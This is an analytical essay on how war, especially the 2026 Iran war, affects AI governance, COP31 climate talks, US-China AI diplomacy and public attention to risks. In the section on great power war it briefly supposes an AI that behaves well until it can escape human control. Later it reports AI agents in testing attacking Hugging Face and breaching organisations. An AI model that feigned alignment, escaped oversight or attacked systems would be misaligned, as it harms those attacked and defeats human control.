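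### How a great power war could affect AI governance

The atomic bomb is the nearest precedent for developing a dangerous new technology during a great power war. The Allies began work on it because they feared that Germany would build one first. By late 1944 American intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, but the project continued. Only one of its physicists, Joseph Rotblat, left because of the news. A wartime race to build advanced AI might also continue after the reason for starting it had gone. It would also have far more money than a peacetime race, since Germany and the Soviet Union each devoted more than half of their national output to the Second World War at its height.

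Secrecy would make such a race harder to supervise. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the British research institute Chatham House, finds that most regulators lack the computing power to test leading AI models, so they depend on what companies choose to show them. A government at war could classify this information and shut out independent testers. It might also protect the most dangerous models better from theft. But neither side would know how carefully the other was working, and each might assume the other was being careless.

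Limits on AI would be difficult to verify even in peacetime. Satellites can count missile silos, but they can't show what an AI model can do, and Wilkinson and colleagues think China cannot accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models. In this respect, limits on what AI systems can do resemble the Biological Weapons Convention more than the test ban. Limits on large data centres would be easier to check, because the centres need huge buildings and a lot of electricity.

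The history of rules for cyber attacks suggests that rivals will accept voluntary rules when nobody can easily check compliance. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* describes 11 norms that a United Nations group produced in 2015, only a year after Russia seized Crimea. The next round of talks ended in deadlock, but states reaffirmed the norms in 2021, and they remain voluntary.

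Armed forces would probably also want fewer restrictions on their own use of AI. The European Union's AI Act already exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and in a long war many more systems could fall under that exemption. A government that thinks it is losing may accept an unreliable system to avoid defeat. Commanders want weapons that obey them, so they would have reason to fix faults that appeared in battle. They would have less reason to look for faults that had not yet caused trouble. For example, a system might behave well only until it had a chance to escape human control.

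How much a war would damage AI governance also depends on how much there is to lose. Wilkinson and colleagues consider binding international limits close to impossible under current conditions, even without a war between the great powers. If they are right, a war would mostly damage the governance that already exists, including national laws, voluntary testing and contact between experts.

### A war over Taiwan

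A war over Taiwan could slow AI development while making it harder to govern. Forecasts that 80,000 Hours collected in June 2023 put the chance of war between the United States and China before 2035 at 17 per cent, and Taiwan is the most obvious place for one to start. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the great majority of the advanced chips that AI developers use. A blockade could stop exports, and an invader might be unable to run the factories because they depend on foreign machines and materials. TSMC's newer plants in Arizona could replace only part of the supply.

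AI progress would slow but probably not stop, because companies would still have the chips already in their data centres and could keep finding ways to use them more efficiently. Governments might reserve scarce chips for the armed forces and a few favoured companies, leaving fewer for universities and public testing bodies. At present, governments could monitor the supply of advanced chips fairly easily because so few factories make them. But they would also build more chip factories of their own, and these rival supply chains would make monitoring harder.

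In the worked example, k is the number by which war multiplies the AI risk. For a war over Taiwan, we can split it into two effects, one for worse governance and one for delay:

k = governance effect × delay effect

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that worse governance would triple the risk and several years of delay would cut it by a third. Then k is 3 × ⅔, or 2, so the war still doubles the risk. The delay would have to remove two-thirds of the risk to cancel out the effect of worse governance. Delay reduces the risk only if people use the extra time to make AI safer. That work also needs chips, and it benefits from cooperation between countries that would now be at war.

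### Whether AI governance needs a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that rapid progress on global AI governance may become possible only after AI causes a crisis, such as a financial crash or the loss of control over an AI system. A visible enough disaster could make governments accept sacrifices they now refuse. After the Chernobyl nuclear accident in 1986, for example, governments took only five months to adopt conventions on reporting nuclear accidents and helping the countries affected. The IPS Journal's *Everyone involved, no one in charge* makes a similar argument about AI, citing the International Energy Agency, which governments quickly created after the oil shock of the 1970s.

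Not every crisis leads to cooperation. Wilkinson and colleagues think it depends on whether people see the crisis as a shared problem, somebody has the accepted authority to act, suitable institutions already exist, and the main players want the same thing. The 2008 financial crisis met these conditions fairly well. It hurt all the major economies at once, and existing institutions could negotiate stricter rules for banks. COVID-19 also hurt every country, but governments mostly responded on their own.

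The case studies all begin with a crisis, so they can't show that governments need a crisis before they act. Smallpox eradication and the Non-Proliferation Treaty are counterexamples, because neither followed a sudden disaster. The test ban fits the argument better, since the Cuban missile crisis had frightened leaders on both sides. Governments could also learn from an AI crisis only if people could recover from it. If the first serious failure were a permanent loss of control, they would have no chance to do so.

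A war is unlikely to have the same effect as an AI accident, because each side is trying to harm the other and blames it for the damage. War can still lead to new institutions, but usually among countries on the same side. For example, the International Energy Agency was created in response to the oil shock that began with an embargo during the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. It brought together oil-importing countries, not the exporters that had imposed the embargo.

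Wilkinson and colleagues want governments to prepare for an AI crisis by drafting treaties in advance, giving public testing institutes emergency powers, and setting up private channels between rival states. A war between the United States and China would leave a draft treaty intact but would probably cut off many contacts between the two countries' officials and researchers. Without those contacts, each government would find it harder to tell whether an AI failure was an accident or an attack.

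## What the Iran war did to climate and AI diplomacy in 2026

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, starting the Iran war, which disrupted oil supplies. The United States is the world's second-largest emitter of greenhouse gases and its leading developer of AI, so if war stops governments from dealing with other dangers, both climate and AI diplomacy should have suffered. The UN climate summit in November did end without its main agreement. But the United States and China agreed on new contacts over AI in September, and their leaders discussed military AI in November, while the conflict with Iran remained unresolved.

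### The war and the talks, month by month

The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Iran responded by restricting traffic through the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil, according to The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026). A ceasefire in April and a memorandum in June broke down. ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) reported that the two sides were still exchanging strikes by late November, though less intensely than in the spring.

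| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 February | The United States and Israel attack Iran, and traffic through Hormuz collapses |
| 1 March | Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in the Gulf |
| 8 April | The United States and Iran begin a ceasefire |
| May | Trump and Xi meet in Beijing |
| June | The United States and Iran sign a memorandum, and climate talks in Bonn stall |
| July | Fighting resumes, and the United Nations holds its Global Dialogue on AI |
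| 25–26 September | The United States and China announce an AI dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents |
| 19 November | Trump and Xi discuss human control of military AI in Shenzhen |
| 22 November | The COP31 climate summit in Antalya ends without its main agreement |
| 4 December | Iran repeats that Hormuz will stay closed until the United States meets seven conditions |

Iran calls the Strait of Hormuz closed, but many tankers still get through. *AVDD Strait of Hormuz SITREP*, a roundup of press reports, cites an estimate by the consultancy Rystad Energy that oil flows from the region had almost recovered by October. Flows then fell by about a fifth in the first half of November, as the climate summit was starting.

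### Why COP31 ended without its main agreement

COP31 was the 2026 meeting of the nearly 200 governments that belong to the UN climate convention. Turkey hosted it, and Australia's climate minister, Chris Bowen, led the negotiations. These meetings normally end with a "cover decision", a political text that sums up what governments intend to do next. Governments argued over the Turkish and Australian version, called the Antalya Pact, for about two days after the scheduled close and then gave up. Hindustan Times' *COP31 failure represents a serious setback for global climate action* calls this the first such failure since Copenhagen in 2009.

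The main dispute was about fossil fuels. At COP28 in Dubai in 2023, governments had agreed to "transition away" from them, and the European Union wanted the pact to repeat that promise. The final draft did not mention fossil fuels, but it called for a huge expansion of carbon capture, which opponents feared would become an excuse to keep producing oil and gas (Mail & Guardian, *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen*, 2026). The EU, Britain, Panama, the Marshall Islands and others rejected the draft.

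Participants disagree about who was to blame. *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision* (Chatterjee and Kung, 2026) blames the EU for threatening to walk out when many developing countries would have adopted the pact despite its faults. Chatterjee and Kung write for the Third World Network, which campaigns for developing countries. The Centre for Science and Environment, an Indian think tank quoted in Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026), puts more weight on rich countries' reluctance to pay. It also reports that Saudi Arabia and Russia objected to a separate text on cutting emissions.

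The dispute over money was about adaptation, or preparing for the effects of warming. Governments had promised in 2025 to triple adaptation finance by 2035, but in Antalya they could not agree on the starting figure or on how to track progress. Donors pledged about $50 million to the UN's Adaptation Fund, about a sixth of what it needs each year to reach its goal of raising at least $1.2 billion between 2026 and 2029.

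Because the pact needed consensus, a few determined governments could stop it over these disagreements. The EU and its allies blocked it because it did not mention fossil fuels, while other governments resisted stronger wording. Bowen said he had run into "unbridgeable red lines".

A war could plausibly do much more damage to a UN climate summit than to talks between Washington and Beijing, because a summit needs many more governments to agree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of 200 governments independently has a 99.5 per cent chance of accepting a text. The chance that they all accept it is 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If a war lowers each government's chance of accepting to 99 per cent, the chance of consensus falls to about 13 per cent. With only two governments, the same change would lower the chance of agreement from 99 to 98 per cent. Real governments negotiate in blocs,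 so the true effect on a summit would be smaller.

### How much the war contributed

The hosts blamed world politics. Bowen described "the most complicated and fraught geopolitical environment in living memory", and Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, spoke of difficult geopolitical times. Al-Monitor's *Climate talks collapse in chaotic end to COP31* (2026) also reports that high energy prices and the war made agreement harder to reach. The hosts had an obvious reason to blame politics rather than the text they had written. But Hindustan Times, which had no such reason, also said that the war and the oil shock had led many governments to put secure energy supplies ahead of the transition.

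Earlier summits provide a rough check.

| Summit | Prominent wars at the time | Did the US government take part? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen, 2009 | Afghanistan, Iraq | Yes | No agreement on the main text |
| Sharm el-Sheikh, 2022 | Ukraine | Yes | Agreement, including a fund for climate damage |
| Dubai, 2023 | Ukraine, Gaza | Yes | Agreement to transition away from fossil fuels |
| Belém, 2025 | Ukraine | No | Agreement without a direct mention of fossil fuels |
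| Antalya, 2026 | Ukraine, Iran | No | No agreement on the main text |

Neither a major war nor an energy shock is enough to prevent agreement. Governments reached a deal at the 2022 summit, nine months after Russia invaded Ukraine, when gas was extremely expensive in Europe. A year later, during the wars in Ukraine and Gaza, they adopted the promise on fossil fuels that they could not repeat in Antalya.

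Belém is the closest comparison because it took place only three months before the Iran war. It nearly ended without an agreed text because of disagreement over the wording on fossil fuels, according to RELX's *COP30's Global 'Collective Effort'*. The hosts secured a text by moving plans for a transition outside the formal negotiations. The dispute that sank the Antalya Pact was therefore already severe before the war.

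American absence has a similar problem as an explanation. The United States left the Paris Agreement in January, a month before it attacked Iran, and sent no delegation to Antalya. But BBC's *What was agreed on climate change at COP30 in Brazil?* notes that it sent no national officials to Belém either. Its absence removed a potential donor and a government that had sometimes helped to broker deals, as when it issued a joint climate statement with China in November 2023, a few weeks before the Dubai summit. It also meant that the United States could not veto any decisions.

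In Antalya, the EU and its allies refused a text much like one they had accepted in Belém the year before. According to RELX, the EU had made fossil fuels a central aim only halfway through the Belém summit. Down To Earth's *COP31 ends with no major deal* reports that in Antalya the EU argued that consensus did not justify a weak result. The war may have made both sides less willing to compromise. It had just reminded importers of the danger of depending on foreign oil, and it gave governments facing shortages a reason to keep every source of supply. Confirming this effect would require evidence of how governments set their negotiating positions, which the public statements in Antalya do not provide.

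The war was probably one strain among several, and the summit might well have failed without it. Negotiators in Bonn in June were already stuck on emissions cuts and adaptation funding. Carbon Brief's *Bonn climate talks* (2026) reports that many diplomats there complained of weakened trust, though the war had begun more than three months earlier.

The damage from the failure was also limited. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that governments adopted many smaller decisions, including fairly modest ones on helping workers through the energy transition and supporting countries struck by climate disasters. They postponed other work until 2027, including talks on what countries must do once warming passes 1.5°C. The Paris Agreement remains in force. According to an estimate in the rejected draft, the world would warm by about 2.6°C even if countries carried out all their current plans. Adopting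 the pact would not by itself have changed those plans.

### The case for electrification

High oil prices also gave governments a reason to use less oil. Replacing petrol cars with electric ones and gas boilers with heat pumps makes a country less dependent on imported fuel. *The lessons from Antalya*, an opinion article in the Cyprus Mail, argues that the wars in Ukraine and Iran strengthened the case for doing so. In July, COP31 president Murat Kurum, Turkey's environment minister, called electrification the "surest way to protect citizens" in an interview listed on Carbon Brief's *COP31 Antalya* page.

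Turkey made electrification a main theme of the summit and promoted a target, known as 35-by-35, to raise electricity's share of the energy that households and businesses use from about 23 per cent to 35 per cent by 2035. Carbon Brief counted around 80 countries that had joined, and Cyprus Mail about 90. The target was also in the draft pact, but it survived the pact's failure because governments could join the pledge separately.

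The pledge is voluntary, and it helps the climate only to the extent that the electricity comes from clean sources. An earlier draft of the pact tied the target to tripling renewable power and improving energy efficiency faster, but the final draft dropped that link. A government worried about fuel imports could generate the extra electricity from its own coal. After the 1973 oil shock, France built a large fleet of nuclear power stations, while other countries burned more coal.

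Nobody can yet say how much of the support for 35-by-35 came from the war. Electric cars and solar panels were becoming cheaper anyway, and a host country's chosen theme usually attracts signatures. The effect on emissions will take years to appear, but the pact's failure was visible the same day, so people who judge the war by the summit alone will tend to notice the harm to climate policy and miss any benefit.

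### What the United States and China agreed about AI

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November. Their governments announced some new arrangements for AI, but no limits on building it.

| Subject | What the governments agreed | What they left open |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue | To hold regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI | What the talks should produce |
| Incidents | To set up a channel for alerting each other | Which incidents would count |
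| Military AI | That humans should stay involved, according to an American official | The wording, which nobody has published |
| Pace of development | Nothing | Whether either side would ever slow down |

The first two came from a summit in Washington in September. The White House calls AI "super intelligence", or SI, so the official name is the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Some commentators compared the incident channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) notes that nobody had explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. At the same summit, the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces.

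Trump made clear that he had not agreed to slow down, saying that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes" and that a country with a lead should not open up its work to a rival, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. By November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the dialogue to include exchanges on how to test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges would be more ambitious than a hotline because they could make an accident less likely, instead of only helping governments respond to one. But the article reports Bessent's hopes before the Shenzhen meeting, not what the two sides later did.

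The understanding on military AI is even less definite. On 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that it meant humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and also that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first rule would require a human to take part even in a decision to shoot down one drone, while the second would let each government decide for itself which actions were major.

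VOA reported that none of the written statements after the talks included the agreement. The Chinese news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), said only that Xi had called for the two countries to work together to ensure that AI "remains under human control". That phrase could refer to all AI or only to weapons. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations", also without giving details.

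Military planning and trade policy continued as before. In September, Pentagon head Pete Hegseth had announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*). Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said competition over AI would not affect the military agreement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). The superpowers kept arms control separate from their other disputes in much the same way.

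The talks at the United Nations involved more countries but committed them to less. The General Assembly had set up the Global Dialogue on AI in August 2025, before the war, to discuss civilian AI. It met in July as planned, but it cannot make binding rules. The United States had told the United Nations in September 2025 that it rejected international control of AI, so the war did not cause that position. Governments have also discussed limits on autonomous weapons at the UN since 2014 without producing a treaty. In November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still calling for a ban, according to *Trump, Xi Agree AI Should Not Be Allowed to Decide* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik.

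### Why the AI talks moved forward

Trade is the most obvious reason Trump and Xi met so often. Their 2025 trade war had disrupted supplies of rare earths, which American manufacturers need. In September 2026 they extended their truce by two months and continued working on tariff cuts covering about $30 billion of goods. The AI dialogue was one result of summits that both leaders wanted for other reasons. American and Chinese officials had also met in Geneva in 2024 to discuss the risks of AI.

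The leaders may have chosen an incident channel because of accidents with AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during tests. If something similar happened to a Chinese company or ministry, Beijing might assume that Washington had ordered the attack. This explanation fits Bessent's statement that the dialogue was meant to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and the agreement came two months after the attack on Hugging Face. But neither government has said that it agreed because of these incidents.

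The incidents did not produce agreement about who was dangerous. Bessent blamed Chinese models for AI-based attacks and said that the best defence was for American laboratories to stay ahead. Someone who believes that can support an emergency channel while opposing any limit on American development, which may be why the two governments agreed on the channel but not on the pace of development. A limit would also be hard to verify and far more expensive than a channel, which costs almost nothing.

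The war delayed the first summit by about six weeks, as Trump postponed his visit to Beijing from around the beginning of April until May. Two more summits followed within the next six months. The war may also have given the US and China something to agree on. In September both said that Iran should honour its promise not to develop nuclear weapons, and that no country should charge tolls on international waterways. China buys a lot of oil from the Gulf, so it too benefits from keeping the Strait of Hormuz open.

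Better relations between the United States and China do not automatically help with every danger. Their September summit made AI incidents a little easier to manage, but it also encouraged trade in coal, the most polluting fossil fuel. According to the White House, China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028.

### Military AI and the attacks on data centres

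The war gave armed forces a reason to use AI quickly, but the most public dispute about military AI began before the fighting. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Pentagon on the condition that nobody use them for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose and argued that a supplier should not decide how the armed forces operate. Anthropic refused to drop the restrictions. On 27 February, the day before the first strikes, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth said he would label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic challenged that decision in court.

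The Wall Street Journal then reported that American forces had used Claude during the attack on Iran anyway, including to assess intelligence and help identify targets. The report relied on unnamed sources, and no public record shows how much the model's output affected any particular strike. Anthropic's restriction covered choosing and attacking targets without human approval, which is different from helping people find them.

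In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon rejected limits on military AI, but it made its demands in peacetime. Preparations for the attack may have made those demands more urgent, but so may rivalry with China or the Trump administration's general dislike of restrictions on AI. We can't tell from the dispute how much the war itself added.

The attacks on data centres are a clearer consequence. On 1 March, drones struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a nearby explosion damaged a third in Bahrain. AFP's *Drones Hit Amazon Data Centers, Facility In Gulf Amid US-Israel-Iran War* (2026) reported that Amazon had confirmed the damage. The Uptime Institute, which studies data centres, called the strikes the first confirmed military attack on one of the largest cloud companies.

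Cloud companies divide each region into several zones so that customers can carry on if one fails. The drones disabled two of the three zones in the Emirates at once, which was more than the system could handle. Banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service had problems. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had targeted the Bahrain site because it ran work for the American military. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that Amazon declined to comment on that claim, and that an Air Force contractor said the Pentagon keeps classified work in facilities used only by the United States.

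In September Amazon told customers that it could not recover data stored only in one of the Emirati zones. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reported that Amazon's Bahrain region was still effectively offline. By late November Iran was threatening to attack American-owned data centres in the Middle East if the United States struck it again.

These attacks make it more plausible that a state would attack data centres to stop a rival's AI project, as the proposal for Mutual Assured AI Malfunction assumes. They show that large commercial data centres can be easy to hit and slow to repair. However, Iran's stated aim was to harm the American military, not to delay more advanced AI, and the sites provided ordinary cloud services to many customers. Amazon still planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on infrastructure. The attacks may persuade companies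 to build fewer data centres in the Gulf, but there is little sign that they slowed AI development overall.

### What one year can show

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that someone began 2026 thinking wars like this one were equally likely to have no effect on climate summits or to double the chance of failure from 20 to 40 per cent. After the Antalya summit failed, that person should think it 67 per cent likely that the war mattered, because failure was twice as probable if it did. For AI, suppose they thought the war was equally likely to have no effect or to halve the chance of a new US–China agreement from 40 to 20 per cent. The September agreement should lower their probability of a harmful effect from 50 to 33 per cent. Someone who treated the two results as tests of a single claim, that war blocks diplomacy on other dangers, would end the year back at 50 per cent, because the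 results cancel out.

Those numbers hold only if nothing else changed, and a great deal did. We can't observe a 2026 with the same leaders, AI incidents and trade dispute but no war in Iran. The closest comparison for climate is the Belém summit. There is hardly any comparison for AI, because the technology and the American government's attitude to China have changed so quickly that 2025 would be a poor guide.

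The events of 2026 show that AI diplomacy can progress during a major war. They are much weaker evidence about whether it could survive a war between great powers, because the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, were not fighting each other. A war between them would probably have ended the summits at which they agreed on the dialogue and the incident channel. It would also have made AI systems and data centres on both sides military targets, as happened on a small scale in the Gulf.

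The next climate summit, in Addis Ababa in 2027, will partly test how much the war explains the Antalya result. If the war has ended and oil is cheap by then, but governments still can't agree to mention fossil fuels, the war will look like a less important cause.

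## Does one crisis take attention and money from another?

People who say that the Iran war distracted governments from the climate usually mean that it used up something climate policy needed. That could be any of at least four resources, and one can run short without the others. Voters may worry about the climate as much as ever while newspapers ignore it, and a finance ministry can keep paying for flood defences that nobody is discussing.

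| Resource | What crowding out would look like | What people can mistake for it |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | The same people say they worry less about climate change after a war begins | Climate change drops in a ranking because war has entered above it |
| Media coverage | Fewer articles and posts about climate change | Its share falls because people are writing more about everything else |
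| Money | A government cuts one budget to pay for another | Two budgets move in opposite directions for separate reasons |
| Officials' time | Negotiators miss or postpone meetings because they are dealing with the crisis | Governments postpone a meeting because they do not want an agreement |

### The finite pool of worry

The psychologist Elke Weber argued that people have a limited capacity for worry, so a frightening new threat makes them worry less about older ones. Researchers call this the finite pool of worry. Early support came from surveys in Britain and the United States, which found less concern about climate change during the recession that began in 2008. But a recession is a poor test, because it also gives people who fear for their jobs a reason to doubt that a problem is real if solving it would be expensive.

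COVID-19 was a better test because it arrived suddenly and frightened almost everyone. In one study, *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry* (2023), Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, including Weber, asked people in the United States, Italy and China about their worries during the pandemic, and tracked Twitter and the news. As COVID-19 took up more attention, climate change received less, but people did not worry about it less. The researchers concluded that attention to threats may be finite, but found limited evidence of a finite pool of worry.

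Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of "finite pool of worry" and COVID-19*, surveyed the same 1,858 people in the United Kingdom in April 2019 and again in June 2020, after three months of lockdown. On three of four measures, people thought climate change was just as serious as before. On the fourth, its seriousness for themselves and their families, the average fell by 0.1 on a five-point scale. Fifty-five per cent said climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33 per cent said COVID-19 was. People who had heard about the climate protests and wildfires between the two surveys did not change their views any differently from people who had not, which suggests that these events were not raising concern and hiding a fall caused by the pandemic.

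Germans in a long-running household survey became more worried about health and the economy during the pandemic, but no less worried about the climate, according to *Environmental preferences and COVID 19* (2023). *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) mentions a small decrease in climate worry in Norway and an increase across several other European countries.

The Russian invasion of Ukraine had a clearer effect. In *The impact of Ukraine’s war outbreak on green preferences in Europe*, D’Ecclesiis, Levi and Patriarca (2025) used a survey that was already under way when the invasion began. They compared people who answered before that day with people who answered after it, about 5,000 in total across nine countries, including Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom. Worry about climate change was about a tenth of a standard deviation lower in the later group. If worry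 follows a bell curve, a drop of that size would move someone from the middle to about the 46th percentile.

People also felt less close to parties with green policies, but their sense of personal responsibility for climate change did not measurably change. Rising energy prices explained part of the move away from green parties, which suggests that a limited capacity for worry was not the only cause. The study could not use interviews from after August 2022, so it could not determine how long the effect lasted.

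A small fall in worry need not reduce support for climate policy. *War and pandemic do not jeopardize Germans' willingness to support climate measures* (Rinscheid and Koos, 2023) concludes that people in Germany did not want other crises to make climate policy a lower priority. A larger European experiment, which Błaszczyk and Dyczek cite as evidence of distraction, asked more than 21,000 people in 17 countries about fuel taxes two months after the invasion. Reminding people of the climate crisis raised support by 12 percentage points. When the reminder also mentioned COVID-19 and Russian aggression, nearly all of that gain disappeared, but support did not fall below its usual level. Campaigners may therefore find it harder to win new support during a war, even if they keep the support they already have.

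The hypothesis fits the evidence least well among people most affected by war. Błaszczyk and Dyczek analysed a telephone survey of 2,014 Ukrainians from September and October 2023. Of those who said the war had completely changed their lives, 56 per cent were highly worried about suffering from climate-related weather in the next three years, compared with 44 per cent of those who rated the war's effect at 5 or less out of 10. Adjusted for age, sex and region, the odds of high rather than low concern were 2.35 times as great in the first group.

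This does not show that the war made Ukrainians more worried about the climate, because nobody surveyed the same people before the invasion, and people who tend to give extreme answers would score high on both questions. But if worry were a fixed quantity, the people the war hurt most should have worried least about the climate.

### Why climate change can fall in a ranking without worrying people less

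In 2022 the war in Ukraine replaced climate change as the main worry of Germans aged 14 to 29, according to Clean Energy Wire's *Ukraine war overtakes climate change as young Germans' main concern*. About 70 per cent said they were worried about the war, but more than half were still worried about climate change, almost the same share as in earlier surveys. One concern can rise in a ranking only if another falls. The German environment agency found a similar pattern among adults, many of whom thought health, education and security were more urgent but were still very concerned about warming (Clean Energy Wire's *Climate action still a priority for most Germans*).

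A lower rank among voters' priorities can delay action on an issue, however much they worry about it. If a parliament has time for four major laws a year, the fifth issue on voters' list has to wait.

During the pandemic, mentions of climate change fell much further than concern about it. Evensen and colleagues found that the share of tweets from the United Kingdom containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent in the year before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent between March and August 2020, while the people they surveyed were hardly less concerned. *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change* (Spisak, State and colleagues, 2022) found that people in the United States shared 80 per cent less climate content on Facebook in the spring of 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires, and then dropped again.

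The effect seems to fade as people get used to a crisis. *Finite pool of worry and emotions in climate change tweets* (2025) reports that climate tweets expressed less fear and anxiety when COVID-19 surged, but this link was strongest in 2020 and weakened over the next two years. Emotion in climate tweets may not reflect what the public feels, because the most anxious people may have switched to tweeting about the virus.

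Governments kept making climate policy during the pandemic, even as people talked about it less. In September 2020 China promised to become carbon neutral by 2060, and in December the European Union raised its 2030 target for cutting emissions from 40 to 55 per cent. EU officials had begun work on the higher target before the pandemic, so public attention may matter more for starting a policy than for finishing one. That would be a problem for AI governance, where most of the policies do not exist yet.

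### Whether fear of an AI catastrophe hides AI's present harms

Critics of the existential risk movement often say that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people, most of them American and the rest British. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. Everyone then rated AI's possible effects.

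The headlines about catastrophe made people think AI more capable of causing one, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause present harms rose too, by 0.18 and 0.12 points, though the second increase could easily be due to chance. In every group of the third experiment, people thought present harms more likely than catastrophic ones.

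One result in the second experiment went the other way. People who had read about catastrophe judged that present harms would matter less if they happened, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. This difference fell just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of hypotheses tested. The third experiment, with 4,800 people, found no such effect.

These results give little guidance on whether AI competes with climate change. A headline about AI escaping human control may remind readers that AI can also take their jobs, but it gives them no reason to think of floods. Participants also rated each danger separately, so they did not have to choose between dangers as an editor does when filling a front page. And reading five headlines is very different from following months of news coverage. The pandemic surveys are a better comparison because they involved two unrelated dangers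 and a crisis that people lived through.

Public concern about extinction from AI might remain weak even in a year with no wars or heatwaves to compete for attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp, and respond more to threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health.

### Comparing the budgets

The world spent $2,887 billion on its armed forces in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's *Global military spending rise continues as European and Asian expenditures surge* (2026). Spending to reduce existential risks is far smaller.

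| Purpose | Approximate amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Armed forces worldwide | $2,887 billion | 2025 |
| Climate finance from richer to poorer countries | $116 billion | 2022 |
| Initial pledges to the Pandemic Fund, which helps poorer countries prepare for outbreaks | $2 billion | From 2022, over several years |
| Private donations for AI safety | Around $100 million | 2024 |
| Budget of the chemical weapons inspectorate | $91 million | 2026 |
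| Private donations for reducing nuclear risk | Tens of millions of dollars | A typical year in the early 2020s |

The rows are not strictly comparable because the climate figure includes loans, and the AI safety figure is a rough estimate that excludes company and government spending. But the differences are so large that better estimates would hardly change the overall comparison. One ten-thousandth of the world's military spending is about $290 million, which is more than private donors gave to AI safety and nuclear risk together. Governments could multiply the small budgets several times over with little effect on their total spending, so they can afford these budgets even while rearming.

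When military budgets rise and others fall, money has not necessarily moved from one to the other. Military spending outside the United States grew by 9.2 per cent in 2025 (Liang, Tian and colleagues, *Trends in World Military Expenditure, 2025*, 2026). That October, UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed a regular budget for 2026 of $3.238 billion, 15.1 per cent less than the year before (Global Issues, *UN faces 'race to bankruptcy' as Guterres unveils sharply reduced 2026 budget*, 2025). The proposed cut of about $576 million was less than 1 per cent of the roughly $81 billion rise in world military spending. Guterres blamed members that paid late or not at all, and he warned of a "race to bankruptcy" four months before the Iran war began.

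A more recent case is the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks compliance with the 1993 chemical weapons treaty. In November 2026 its head, Sabrina Dallafior, said that members still owed about €20 million, a quarter of its annual budget, and asked every division to pause operations from 1 December (TASS's *OPCW to partially suspend operations starting December 1* (2026)). The pause could delay the destruction of chemical weapons that inspectors have found in Syria since the fall of Bashar al-Assad. By October the United States had paid only a fifth of the €17 million it owed for the year, according to a weapons expert quoted in The Times of Israel's *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026).

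The United States stopped paying in full in a year when it was at war and Congress had approved more than $1 trillion for the military (Asia Pacific Defence Reporter). But the missing €13.6 million would cover about eight minutes of that military spending. The United States had also fallen behind on its payments to the World Trade Organization (Le Poidevin, *WTO plans 10% budget cut as US falls back into arrears*, 2026) and demanded heavy cuts at a European security body (Reuters, *OSCE nations agree on first budget in five years*, 2026). A general reluctance to fund international organisations explains this pattern better than a need to pay for the war. American military spending fell in 2025, mainly because the government approved no new military aid for Ukraine, so that year's figures do not show money simply moving from diplomacy to weapons.

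Private donors' budgets are closer to fixed, but their decisions can also give the false impression that one cause took money from another. In 2021 the MacArthur Foundation, then the largest private funder of work on nuclear risk, announced that it would leave the field. Four years later it helped to lead a coalition of foundations that promised $500 million for work on AI and society. It had decided to leave nuclear work before ChatGPT was released, after reviewing whether its nuclear programme could achieve its goals.

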